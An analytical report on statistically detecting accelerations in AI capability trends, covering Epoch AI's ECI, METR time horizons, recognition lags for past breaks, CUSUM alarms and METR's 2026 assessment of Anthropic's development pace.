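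Epoch AI's hinge for the time horizon series falls in October 2024, after the first reasoning models and outside the interval for the ECI, so the two series do not give a single date. The safest description is that the change took place during 2024, probably in more than one step. None of the data support a date as precise as 8 April.

### Mathematics, code and other work

The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Developers have focused on improving models at both. Both are also well suited to reinforcement learning, because a computer can check most of the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

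WeirdML's different result is harder to explain, because it also tests programming. Epoch AI suggests that the reason is its format, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. If so, the acceleration may be narrower than "mathematics and code" implies, and may depend partly on how much a model can test and correct its work.

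However, WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to establish the old slope well, so a break could easily be missed. Its result is weak evidence against a general acceleration, and the other three measures are weak evidence for acceleration outside their own fields.

METR's tasks have a similar bias. They come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores all of them. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for "messiness", features of real work such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but their success rates improved about as quickly on those as on the others. This offers some reassurance about the general trend, but none of the tasks scored more than 8 out of 16 for messiness, and Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper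 would score between 9 and 15.

### The objection to the scale

A deeper objection is that neither measure can show whether capability accelerated, because equal steps on its scale may not be equal steps in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* develops this argument and suggests that models may have improved at a steady rate in 2024 while the tests became more sensitive to improvement.

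For the ECI, the argument turns on a third quantity in Epoch AI's statistical model, besides capability C and difficulty D. Each benchmark also has a discrimination α, which sets how steeply scores rise with capability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a new model raises the score on a benchmark from 27% to 73%, capability has risen by two units if α is 1, but by only one if α is 2. An estimate of α that is too low for recent benchmarks would therefore make recent models appear to improve faster than they did.

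The statistical model can in principle allow for more sensitive tests, because it estimates α from the data. But this requires assuming that every benchmark has a curve of the same basic shape, and other shapes can fit the scores about as well. The essay finds that benchmarks from 2024 onward have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones in Epoch AI's model, or about twice when the model's penalty on high values of α is removed. If the larger figure is right, the penalty could exaggerate recent growth by roughly a third, which would explain a substantial part of the acceleration but not all of it.

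The newer benchmarks also test different skills. Many involve mathematics, programming or multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Adding these benchmarks changes what the index measures, so models that are good at those skills appear to have gained more in general. On this view, the WeirdML result is expected, because a single benchmark keeps the same tasks and sensitivity throughout.

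The time horizon may have a similar problem. METR's shortest tasks consist of single steps, while most of the others require many. If a task has 20 steps and any error causes failure, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 98% raises the success rate for the whole task from 36% to 67%. On a single-step task, the same improvement adds only 3 percentage points. The total score on METR's tasks begins to rise faster at around 25%, about where models have passed most of the short tasks and start to make progress on the long ones. The ECI and the time horizon could therefore both show an acceleration in 2024 because both moved to harder, more sensitive tests at that point.

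Exploratory work by Kwa and colleagues is evidence against this explanation. When they left out the single-step tasks, the doubling time for 2024 models was still much shorter than the one for the longer record. The move from short tasks to long ones cannot have caused a speed-up in data that contain only long tasks. However, this comparison involved very few models.

Uneven difficulty among the longer tasks is harder to dismiss, because in 2024 frontier models crossed most of Nguyen and Fithian's easy range, from about 2 to 30 minutes. GPT-4 Turbo had a horizon of about seven minutes in April, and o1 reached 39 minutes in December. Some of the growth in 2024 was therefore probably easier than it looks on a logarithmic scale.

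The unevenness can explain part of the change, but if it were the only cause, growth should have slowed in 2025, and it stayed fast. In METR's revised figures, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. It doubled every 113 days, much faster than the long-run rate.

Capability still has no natural unit. Anyone asking whether AI "really" accelerated has to define an equal step in capability, and no test result can supply that definition. Forecasts of the ECI or the time horizon do not need one, because a change in a measure's growth rate affects its later values whatever caused it. But the two measures do not independently confirm a broader change, since they share many of the same kinds of task and a similar statistical model.

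### The trend up to September 2026

Later models have continued on the faster trend. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI reports growth of 14 points a year among reasoning models since September 2024, compared with six for other models. Each rate describes the models that led their group at release, 13 with reasoning and 10 without.

The new scores also test the December 2025 fit. Extended to 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the hinge predicts a record of 162.9 points. Epoch AI scored the model at 162.5. A single line through the same 17 data points predicts 156.9. Scores shift slightly when Epoch AI updates the index, but by much less than that gap. This is stronger evidence for faster growth than the AIC comparison, because the hinge was chosen without the new scores.

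The record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, so growth has not kept accelerating. If it had been accelerating smoothly since 2022, the rate should have continued to rise. The steady rate suggests that the change was largely complete within 2024, but it doesn't show in which month the change occurred.

No model in the dataset beat Claude Fable 5 between June and mid-August 2026. By 13 August, the trend line had reached 164.5 points, two points above the record. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record holder had a lower bound of 161.2, so a gap of this size does not indicate a slowdown.

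The time horizon has become less useful for checking whether the faster growth continues. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR has warned since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, and at the growth rate since 2024, going from 12 to 16 hours takes about five weeks.

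## How long recognition took, and how much of the delay the data required

OpenAI published the first measurement of faster growth in training compute more than eight years after that growth began. Epoch AI dated the 2024 acceleration in capabilities only about 20 months after it began. The table also shows the lags for two other breaks, the slowdown among the largest training runs and the speed-up in parameter counts.

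| Break | Recognition | Lag from best date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute speeds up, 2010 | First measurement, May 2018 | 8.4 years | 6.4–9.9 years |
| | Comparison of two periods, November 2019 | 9.9 years | 7.9–11.4 years |
| | Formal dating, February 2022 | 12.1 years | 10.1–13.6 years |
| Largest training runs slow down, January 2018 | First report, early 2021 | About 3 years | 1.5–4.5 years |
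| | Formal dating, May 2024 | 6.3 years | 4.8–7.6 years |
| Parameter counts speed up, mid-2018 | Estimate by eye, June 2021 | 3 years | 2.5–5.5 years |
| | Regression on both periods, July 2022 | 4 years | 3.5–6.5 years |
| ECI speeds up, April 2024 | First hint, March 2025 | 11 months | 7–24 months |
| | Formal dating, December 2025 | 20 months | 16–33 months |

The last column shows the range of lags implied by the uncertainty in each break date. For training compute, the break could lie between mid-2008, where the two fitted lines cross, and the start of 2012, where OpenAI drew its boundary. For parameter counts, the possible break dates range from 2016 to 2018. The other two ranges are based on Epoch AI's 90% intervals.

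The break in parameter counts has not been formally dated. Villalobos and colleagues estimated growth before and after mid-2018, but did not test how much earlier or later the break could be placed.

Kwa and colleagues gave the first hint of the capabilities break, but they were writing about METR's time horizon, not the ECI. Epoch AI dates the break in the time horizon to October 2024, only five months before Kwa and colleagues published their paper. The lag is therefore five or eleven months, depending on whether the two series reflect one change or two.

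The growth rate OpenAI reported may already have been out of date when it was published. The best estimate puts the slowdown among the largest runs four months before OpenAI's post, though the margin of error is wide enough that it may have come after the post. Lyzhov later wrote that the trend had ended at about the time of publication. Either way, the eight-year lag in recognizing the previous break was long enough for the next one to occur at about the time the previous one was reported.

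### The shortest possible wait

Some of each lag was unavoidable, because a new slope takes time to stand out from the noise. The minimum detection times below are this report's own estimates, based on published figures.

Suppose that r systems appear each year after a break, at even intervals, and that they scatter around the new trend with a standard deviation of σ. After T years, there are rT of them. The standard error of a fitted slope is σ divided by the square root of the summed squared distances between the systems' dates and their average date. For evenly spaced dates that sum is about rT × T²/12, which gives:

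standard error = σ√(12/r) / T^1.5

If the slope changed by Δ, an analyst who wants the change to be at least z standard errors has to wait until Δ equals z times this quantity. Solving for T gives the minimum detection time:

T = (zσ√(12/r) / Δ)^(2/3)

This version lets the new line start at any level. If the analyst knows the break date and makes the new line start where the old one ends, √12 becomes √3, because distances are then measured from the break instead of the middle of the new period. This shortens the wait by 37%.

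Setting z = 2 gives roughly a 5% chance of a false alarm when the analyst picks the date in advance. When the date is chosen from the data, z = 3 is more realistic because its square, 9, is close to Andrews's threshold of 8.68. The estimates below range from z = 2 with a known date to z = 3 with a free line, and the longer wait is always about twice the shorter.

After exactly T years, the chance of detection is only 50%, because the estimated change is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. An analyst who wants an 80% chance has to wait about a fifth to a quarter longer.

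The formula also implies that collecting more systems helps little, since halving the wait takes eight times as many a year. Reducing the scatter by a factor of 2.8 has the same effect, so a few careful measurements of a steady quantity can be more useful than a large, mixed database.

Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark scores in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, then recorded how long their method took to detect the change. When they raised the noise eightfold, detection took 4.1 times as long on average, close to the factor of 8^(2/3), or 4, that the formula predicts. Detection was also 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

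In one simulated example, the method identified the acceleration after about three months. That speed would be hard to match with the real index. The shorter ECI estimate below is eight months, and reducing it to three would require scatter about a quarter of its actual size or about 19 times as many record-setting models.

### When the data became sufficient

Applied to the four speed-ups for which the necessary figures are available, the formula gives the following estimates.

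| Series and break date | Systems a year (r) | Scatter (σ) | Change in slope per year (Δ) | Minimum detection time | Data sufficient by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, start of 2010 | 3.3 | 1.0 OOM | 0.46 OOM | 2.6–5.4 years | Mid-2012 to mid-2015 |
| Parameter counts, mid-2018 | 32 | 1.5 OOM | 0.77 OOM | 1.1–2.3 years | Late 2019 to late 2020 |
| ECI, April 2024 | 6.8 | 2.85 points | 7.1 points | 8–16 months | December 2024 to August 2025 |
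| Time horizon, October 2024 | 8.3 | 0.08 OOM | 0.22 OOM | 7–14 months | May to December 2025 |

The figures for training compute come from the 20 systems that Sevilla and colleagues list for 2010 to 2016. The fitted line accounts for 55% of the variation in the systems' compute, which implies a scatter of about one order of magnitude. The change in slope is calculated from the doubling times of 21.3 and 5.7 months. Using the rounded slopes of 0.2 and 0.6 instead would lengthen the wait slightly, to between 3 and 6 years.

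Parameter counts are noisier than training compute, but Villalobos and colleagues had almost ten times as many systems a year and a larger change to detect. Their post-2018 regression uses 129 systems and accounts for 31% of the variation. The regression covers every field, while the first report of the break covered language models alone, so the estimate matches the lag only loosely.

Of the 17 models that set ECI records in Epoch AI's data, 11 came out after the break. The scatter of 2.85 points is an average over the whole series, and the oldest models account for much of it. The scatter after the break was about 1.7 points, and using that figure would shorten the estimated wait to between 6 and 12 months. But the ECI's old growth rate is also uncertain, with an interval from 6 to 11 points a year. Allowing for that uncertainty would raise the upper end of the original estimate from 16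 months to about 20.

Time horizons scatter little around their trend, given how uncertain each measurement is. In Epoch AI's table, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from about 1.8 to 20 hours, yet the nine records from October 2024 to November 2025 lie within about 20% of a straight line on average. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon, because the errors of different models are highly correlated. If the test's tasks happen to be easy for their length, every model's horizon rises together and the slope hardly changes.

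By this estimate, Kwa and colleagues published their hint before there was enough time-horizon data to confirm it or rule it out, which fits how cautiously they presented it.

The shorter estimate for training compute is optimistic in assuming that an analyst in 2012 knew where the old trend line stood in 2010. There were only 19 earlier systems, and they scatter around the line by about 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOM), which leaves its 2010 level uncertain by roughly 0.7 OOM.

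This uncertainty matters even more for the date of the break. An error of 0.7 OOM in the level of the old line moves its crossing with the new one by about a year and a half, no matter how many systems come out later. Waiting from 2016 to 2022 therefore did little to make the date more precise. That would require finding more papers from before 2010.

All four estimates assume that a system enters the data on the day it comes out. Many of the systems in the compute and parameter datasets qualified because they had more than 1,000 citations, which take years to accumulate. An analyst in 2013 could not have known which recent papers would reach that number, though the systems that set records for training compute would have been easier to identify.

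### Where the rest of the time went

Subtracting the minimum detection time from each lag gives the delay caused by people rather than by a lack of data. In the next table, "nobody collecting it" is the time when enough results existed but nobody had combined them or built a suitable measure. "Dispute" is the time when researchers had reported a break but disagreed about what had happened.

| Recognition | Total lag | Waiting for data | Nobody collecting it | Dispute |
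|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, first measurement | 8.4 years | 2.6–5.4 years | 3.0–5.8 years | None |
| Parameter counts, estimate by eye | 3 years | 1.1–2.3 years | 0.7–1.9 years | None |
| Largest runs' slowdown, formal dating | 6.3 years | Part of the first 3 years | Part of the first 3 years | About 3 years |
| ECI, formal dating | 20 months | 8–16 months | 4–12 months | None |

An error in the break date changes only the part of the delay that people added, because the minimum detection time does not depend on when the break happened. Nobody collected the data for 1.0 to 3.8 years if training compute began growing faster in 2012, or for 4.5 to 7.3 years if it did so in mid-2008. It is therefore likely, but not certain, that people added several years of delay.

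Collecting the data was tedious but required no new method. OpenAI could calculate training compute for most of its 15 systems from the papers' descriptions, and it checked most of the figures with the authors. As Carey noted, people already knew that experiments had grown, just not how fast.

OpenAI's worked examples show that the doubling time for compute could have been estimated as early as December 2015. Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system from that month, took about 56 times as much compute as AlexNet had in September 2012. That is a doubling every 6.7 months, close to the rate that researchers accept today. Doubling every two years would have increased compute only threefold over the same period.

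Two papers would not have been enough to establish a trend, however. The same list includes DQN, an Atari-playing system that came out after AlexNet but used about 200 times less compute. An analyst who compared those two would have concluded that training runs were shrinking. With scatter that large, seeing the trend required a dozen or more systems and someone who thought the question was worth the effort.

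Researchers who tracked parameter counts instead of training compute would have missed this break. In the 2021 article on parameter counts, Epoch AI found no break around 2011 or 2012 in any field. Parameter counts are easier to collect because papers often state them or describe the network well enough to work them out, whereas papers seldom reported training compute.

OpenAI's figure spread quickly after publication. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) repeated the growth rate the next day and noted that nobody there had verified the calculations. The comparison with the older era reached the press in November 2019, when Hao's *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times faster* (2019) covered OpenAI's addendum in *MIT Technology Review*. The factor of seven is the ratio of a two-year doubling time to one of 3.4 months. Sevilla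 and colleagues' later estimates imply a factor of 3.7, so readers learned of the break promptly, but the reported speed-up was about twice the actual one.

Another 3.8 years passed between the first measurement and the formal dating. Little of this delay came from dispute about the 2010 break itself. The sources that disputed OpenAI's growth rate were arguing about what happened after 2015, and they agreed that compute growth had sped up with deep learning. Sevilla and colleagues spent some of the time assembling their dataset, but the published record doesn't show how much of the delay was due to that work and how much to nobody studying the question.

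For parameter counts, the 2021 article describes similar work, which involved reading hundreds of technical papers. It offered readers $5 for each mistake they found or system they added, up to a total of $600. The regression came 13 months later.

The additional 4 to 12 months it took to date the ECI break, by contrast, went largely into creating the measure. Companies and researchers published benchmark scores throughout 2024, but Ho and colleagues described their method of combining them only in 2025. If detecting the break required close to the longest estimated time, hardly any of the delay was avoidable.

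METR avoided this problem because it was already testing new models itself, so it could comment on a possible break as soon as one began to appear. This is the clearest sign among the four cases that regular measurement shortens the lag, though the time horizon also has much less scatter than training compute.

Disagreement delayed recognition by years in only one case, the slowdown among the largest training runs. About three years passed between Lyzhov's report of a stall and Epoch AI's formal dating of the slowdown. During that time, researchers disagreed over whether growth had slowed or a separate group of large systems had appeared. Some of that debate was useful, because the first report had greatly exaggerated the change.

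### Why the lags cannot be averaged

Four breaks are too few for a meaningful average, and they are not independent. Three come from overlapping collections of systems, often compiled by the same people. The ECI and the time horizon include many of the same kinds of task, so the first table treats them as one case.

The list also leaves out every break that nobody has recognized. Such a break has no recognition date, so its lag can't be measured, even if it happened decades ago. The average lag among recognized breaks must therefore be shorter than the average among all breaks, and there is no way to tell by how much.

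It is hard to say whether recognition has become faster, because recent lags would look short even if it had not. A break from 2010 could have a lag of 12 years by 2022, but a break from April 2024 could have a lag of at most about two and a half years by October 2026. If some other series changed in 2024 and nobody notices for eight years, that break will not appear on a list like this until 2032.

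Two facts still suggest that part of the improvement is real. Epoch AI and METR now update their measurements regularly, whereas nobody kept a comparable record of training compute in 2012. The minimum detection time for the capability measures is also several times shorter. But both facts concern how the measurements work, and the lags themselves add little support.

Large breaks are easier to notice than small ones. If the growth of training compute had changed by half as much, the minimum detection time would have been 59% longer. A modest break in a noisy series could easily go unnoticed until the next break. Noise can also make a break look larger than it is, and people are more likely to report it when that happens. Using the reported size in the formula then gives a minimum detection time that is too short.

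Recognition dates cover only what people published. An AI company that tracked its own experiments could have known about the growth in training compute years before 2018 without telling anyone. An obscure paper or talk may also contain an earlier measurement.

### Two breaks in the American economy

Economic series are a useful comparison because governments collect them on a fixed schedule, so delays in recognizing a break have little to do with missing data.

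Economists usually date the slowdown in US productivity growth to 1973, and they were writing about it before the end of the decade, which was about as early as the data allowed. In productivity data, a good or bad year changes the starting point for all later years, so the analyst has to compare average growth rates instead of fitting a line through scattered points. Detecting a drop of Δ in the growth rate then takes at least (zσ/Δ)² years, where σ is the standard deviation of annual growth and z is the number of standard errors required. If growth drops by 1.5 percentage points and σ is about the same size, the minimum is about four years for z = 2 and nine years for z = 3.

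The fall in the volatility of US output took much longer to recognize. Quarterly growth became far steadier around 1984, but the studies that established the break came out about 15 years later. Kim and Nelson's *Has the U.S. Economy Become More Stable?* appeared in 1999, and McConnell and Perez-Quiros's *Output Fluctuations in the United States* in 2000.

Economists could have detected this change with far less than 15 years of data. If n quarterly growth rates are independent and normally distributed, the standard error of the logarithm of their variance is about √(2/n). A fall of two-thirds in the variance changes its logarithm by 1.1. Allowing for the uncertainty in the earlier variance, that change reaches two standard errors after about 7 quarters and three after about 17, or roughly two to four years. Real growth rates don't fully meet these assumptions, so detection would probably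 have taken somewhat longer, but it would still have been possible long before 1999.

Part of the extra delay was reasonable caution. A few calm years could have been just an expansion without a recession, and the United States did not enter its next recession until 1990. Andrews's thresholds for testing for a break at an unknown date were also not available until 1993. But although economists already followed productivity growth closely, few were checking whether the size of its fluctuations, or those of output, had changed. Few people were checking for the break in training compute either, but for the volatility break, the US government had been publishing the necessary numbers every quarter.

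## Detecting a break while it is happening

A series can change without anyone noticing even if new figures come out every quarter, so someone has to keep checking it. But the tests described earlier are meant to be run once, on a finished record. Repeating them whenever a new model comes out gives many chances to mistake noise for a change. In a simple comparison of averages, testing at the 5% level after each of 20 equal batches of data produces at least one false alarm about 25% of the time.

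Hinge regressions are also weakest at the newest end of a series. An analyst who excludes 10% of a four-year record at each end cannot find a break in the latest five months.

Statisticians have developed sequential methods for detecting a break while it is happening. The analyst sets an alarm threshold in advance, knowing that the checks will continue indefinitely. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real breaks. The right choice depends on whether false alarms or late detection would do more harm.

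### How a cumulative sum works

One of the simplest sequential methods is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for quality control. It adds up how far new measurements lie above the old trend. Several high values in a row are much less likely to be noise than a single one.

The analyst first fits the old trend and estimates the scatter σ around it. For each new model, z is the distance of its score above the trend line, divided by σ. The running sum S then changes as follows:

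new S = max(0, old S + z − k)

The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k, often 0.5, pulls S back toward zero while the old trend holds. Because S can't fall below zero, a long run of low scores can't hide a later rise.

Suppose a made-up index rises by 8 points a year, with a new model every two months and a scatter (σ) of 2 points. Growth then doubles to 16 points a year when model 4 comes out. Each later model lies, on average, 1.33 points (0.67σ) further above the old trend line than the model before it.

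| Model | Months since the break | z | z − 0.5 | Running sum S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | −4 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 10 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 7.1 |

Model 3 is further above the line than model 5, but the next score is low, so the sum returns to zero. With a threshold of 4, the alarm goes off at model 8, eight months after the break. The last model at which the sum was zero, model 5, also gives an estimate of the break date, which is two months too late.

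The next table shows what other thresholds would have meant. The average waits come from a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed noise.

| Threshold h | Average wait for a false alarm | Detection delay in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 models (6.5 years) | 6 months |
| 3 | 119 models (20 years) | 8 months |
| 4 | 338 models (56 years) | 8 months |
| 5 | 938 models (156 years) | 10 months |

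Raising the threshold from 2 to 5 makes false alarms 24 times less frequent and delays detection by only four months. This matters most to people who watch many series, because someone watching ten unrelated series with a threshold of 2 would get a false alarm about every eight months.

These figures are too optimistic for AI trends because they assume the analyst knows the old trend exactly. If the analyst in the example had put the old growth rate at 6 points a year instead of 8, the sum would pass 4 after ten models, or 20 months, even with no break and no noise. The ECI's growth rate before 2024 is uncertain by at least that much. The analyst can re-estimate the old slope with each new model instead of relying on a fixed line, but the estimates then become noisier.

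### An alarm tested on simulated models

Ho and colleagues tested an alarm of this second kind on simulated data, where they knew whether and when progress had sped up. Their example simulation has 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years, and the speed of progress suddenly doubles in 2027. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the simulation discards scores below 5% or above 95%.

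Using only the benchmark scores, the analyst estimates each model's capability, selects the models that set records, and fits a hinge, estimating its date as well. The analyst then divides the slope after the hinge by the slope before it, and counts an acceleration as detected if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

The method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months when noise was moderate and all models accelerated together. More noise slowed detection about as much as the minimum-detection formula predicts. The size of the acceleration hardly mattered, with a fourfold acceleration taking only slightly less time to detect than a twofold or an eightfold one.

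This result is strange because larger changes should be detected much sooner. By the same formula, an eightfold acceleration should take just over a quarter as long to detect as a doubling. One possible explanation is that many of the early detections happened by chance. When only a few models have come out since the supposed break, the new slope is so uncertain that the ratio can exceed the threshold whatever the true growth rate is.

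The false alarms support this explanation. In simulations without any acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of observation. Ho and colleagues call their procedure *ad hoc*, recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations to examine further, and suggest that sequential methods might do better.

The simulated data may also have been unrealistically clean. As printed, the paper's formula for model capabilities includes random noise before the break but not after it. This could be a misprint, but if the simulations also left out the later noise, detection would be slower with real models.

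On real benchmark scores, the same procedure found a break in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95. The threshold was 2, so the break did not count as an acceleration, even though the data by then covered about a year and a half after it. The narrow miss has little statistical meaning, since Epoch AI's interval for the ratio in its later fit runs from 1.3 to 3.1. But the threshold is flawed, because if the rate of progress has exactly doubled, the estimated ratio will fall below 2 in about half of all checks, no matter how much data there is. An analyst who wants to catch doublings reliably needs a lower threshold, which would produce even more false alarms.

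### What an alarm is worth

How much an alarm should change someone's mind also depends on how common real accelerations are. Suppose that 10% of the periods an analyst watches contain a real acceleration, that the method detects 90% of those, and that it raises a false alarm in 38% of the other periods, which is the average from the simulations. Out of 1,000 periods, the 100 with an acceleration produce 90 alarms, and the other 900 produce 342 false ones. Only 90 of the 432 alarms are real, so an alarm raises the probability of an acceleration from 10% to about 21%.

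| False alarm rate | Probability of a real acceleration after an alarm |
|---|---|
| 5% | 67% |
| 14% | 42% |
| 38% | 21% |
| 54% | 16% |

An alarm from this method raises the probability of an acceleration from 10% to 21%. That may be enough to justify a closer look, but not an expensive response. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because it lowers the probability from 10% to under 2%.

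A second alarm from an independent series would raise the probability from 21% to 38%. But the ECI and METR's time horizon are not independent, so after an alarm from one, an alarm from the other would raise the probability by much less.

### Why months became more than a year

In a summary of the paper, Epoch AI wrote that the method could become "an early warning signal of rapid capabilities accelerations" because it detected a doubling within two to three months in the simulations. Formally dating the 2024 acceleration took about 20 months.

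Noise accounts for part of the difference. In the example settings, simulated models scatter around their trend by about seven weeks' worth of progress. The scatter in Epoch AI's fit to the real ECI was about four months' worth at the old growth rate. By the minimum-detection formula, the larger scatter alone would double the wait.

Real records are also rarer. The simulation produces 60 models a year, while only about seven a year set a record on the ECI after the 2024 break. This could double the wait again, or lengthen it somewhat less, because not all of the simulated models set records either. Together, the two differences would turn a wait of two to three months into one of roughly eight to twelve.

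The real dataset has 1,324 scores for 179 models, or about 7.4 per model, compared with 7.5 for each simulated model, so sparse testing may be less of a problem than it seems. But in the simulation, every score is available as soon as a model comes out. Ho and colleagues had to leave out real models with three or fewer scores, so a new model could enter the analysis only after somebody had tested it on at least four benchmarks. Their data ended on 17 November 2025, so it missed Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out shortly afterward.

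The newest benchmarks provide the least reliable information at first. When nearly every model does badly on a test, the test's difficulty is hard to estimate, and Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate it. The simulated benchmarks have a similar problem near the frontier, but real ones often appear in groups and focus on the skills developers are currently improving.

Finally, the simulated growth rate changes on a single day. Epoch AI notes that real accelerations may be more gradual and that detecting them will require other methods. In late 2024, an observer who saw a high score from one of the first reasoning models could not know whether later models would follow the old trend or the new one.

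A simple forecast could still have given a useful warning. Ho and colleagues extended the frontier trend as it stood at the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and found that it slightly underestimated the records of the following year. An observer comparing each new record with that forecast would have seen the gap widen during 2025, but nobody could have made this particular comparison at the time because the ECI did not exist yet.

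### Faster growth from a changing mix

Revenue figures are attractive for live monitoring because they arrive quickly and do not depend on benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026.

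A CUSUM on total revenue would probably have set off an alarm, but most of the speed-up could have happened without any company growing faster. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased.

In a made-up example of this effect, one company has revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has revenue of 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes. Someone watching the total should therefore check its parts before calling the change a break. Todd points out that the open question is whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it accounts for most of the industry's revenue. If it can, the industry will have sped up.

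### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most important unsettled claim of 2026 concerns Anthropic. METR reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October, and published its assessment on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main measurement, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

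The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. They rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterward, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends. The earlier rate is close to that of the public ECI after its 2024 break. If METR is right, this is a second acceleration.

Random noise is unlikely to explain the result. On a logarithmic scale, a ratio of 1.9 is about four standard errors above no change, given the published interval. That would pass even Andrews's thresholds, though they are only a rough guide here.

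Biases in the measurement are a more serious concern. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of METR's reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

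The ratio also depends on which models are included. It fell to 1.4 when METR added other companies' models, as Globaia reports. METR thinks the lower figure could be more accurate if Anthropic trailed the frontier in 2025 and has since been catching up. But it could be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks.

It is also unclear whether the change is a lasting rise in the growth rate or a one-off jump. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single step at Claude Mythos, with the same growth rate before and after it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) METR could also include unreleased Anthropic models, which raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 documentation, to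 1.9. If growth had returned to its earlier rate after a single jump, newer models should have lowered the estimate.

But this evidence comes from only a few models. The Indian Express lists three recent unreleased ones, whose training ended between July and October 2026. They probably share many methods, so their scores are not three independent signs of faster growth. The end of the series would also look steeper if these models, which have no release dates, were plotted at the end of their training and older models at their release.

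The public index gives a weaker signal. Globaia reports that the record on Epoch AI's index reached 174 points in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's trend from September would have predicted about 168. Given the scatter since the 2024 break, this six-point gap would add about 3 to a CUSUM, which is not enough on its own to exceed a threshold of 4. Epoch AI's regular updates can also move scores by a few points. METR's time horizon doesn't help much because its tasks are too easy to measure the latest models well.

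### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's safety measures to what its models can do, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that the company appeared to have crossed this threshold already.

The benchmark scores alone cannot show whether the pace of progress has doubled, because a ratio of 2 lies well inside the interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Ho and colleagues had the same difficulty with their ratio of 1.95. A company that has to act when the pace doubles will often be unable to tell whether it has, even when progress has clearly sped up. Requiring the doubling to be "sustained" also delays any response, because the company must wait for enough evidence that the faster pace will last.

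Anthropic's first approach to the question relied less on trends. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research and development. METR criticized the report's use of a staff survey, including the small sample and the framing of the questions, and thought the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration. If the faster growth began in October 2025, it had been under way for about four months when Anthropic published the report.

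Surveys are quick but hard to interpret. In informal polls in October 2026, staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with Anthropic's best internal model as they would be without AI. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because faster individual work does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

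METR also estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. This estimate is much less certain than the acceleration itself. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but a trend line cannot show how much of the speed-up came from AI assistance and how much from better ideas or data.

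Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify but said many of METR's conclusions match his own. He promised a report within weeks on the company's pace and its position under the scaling policy, in the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

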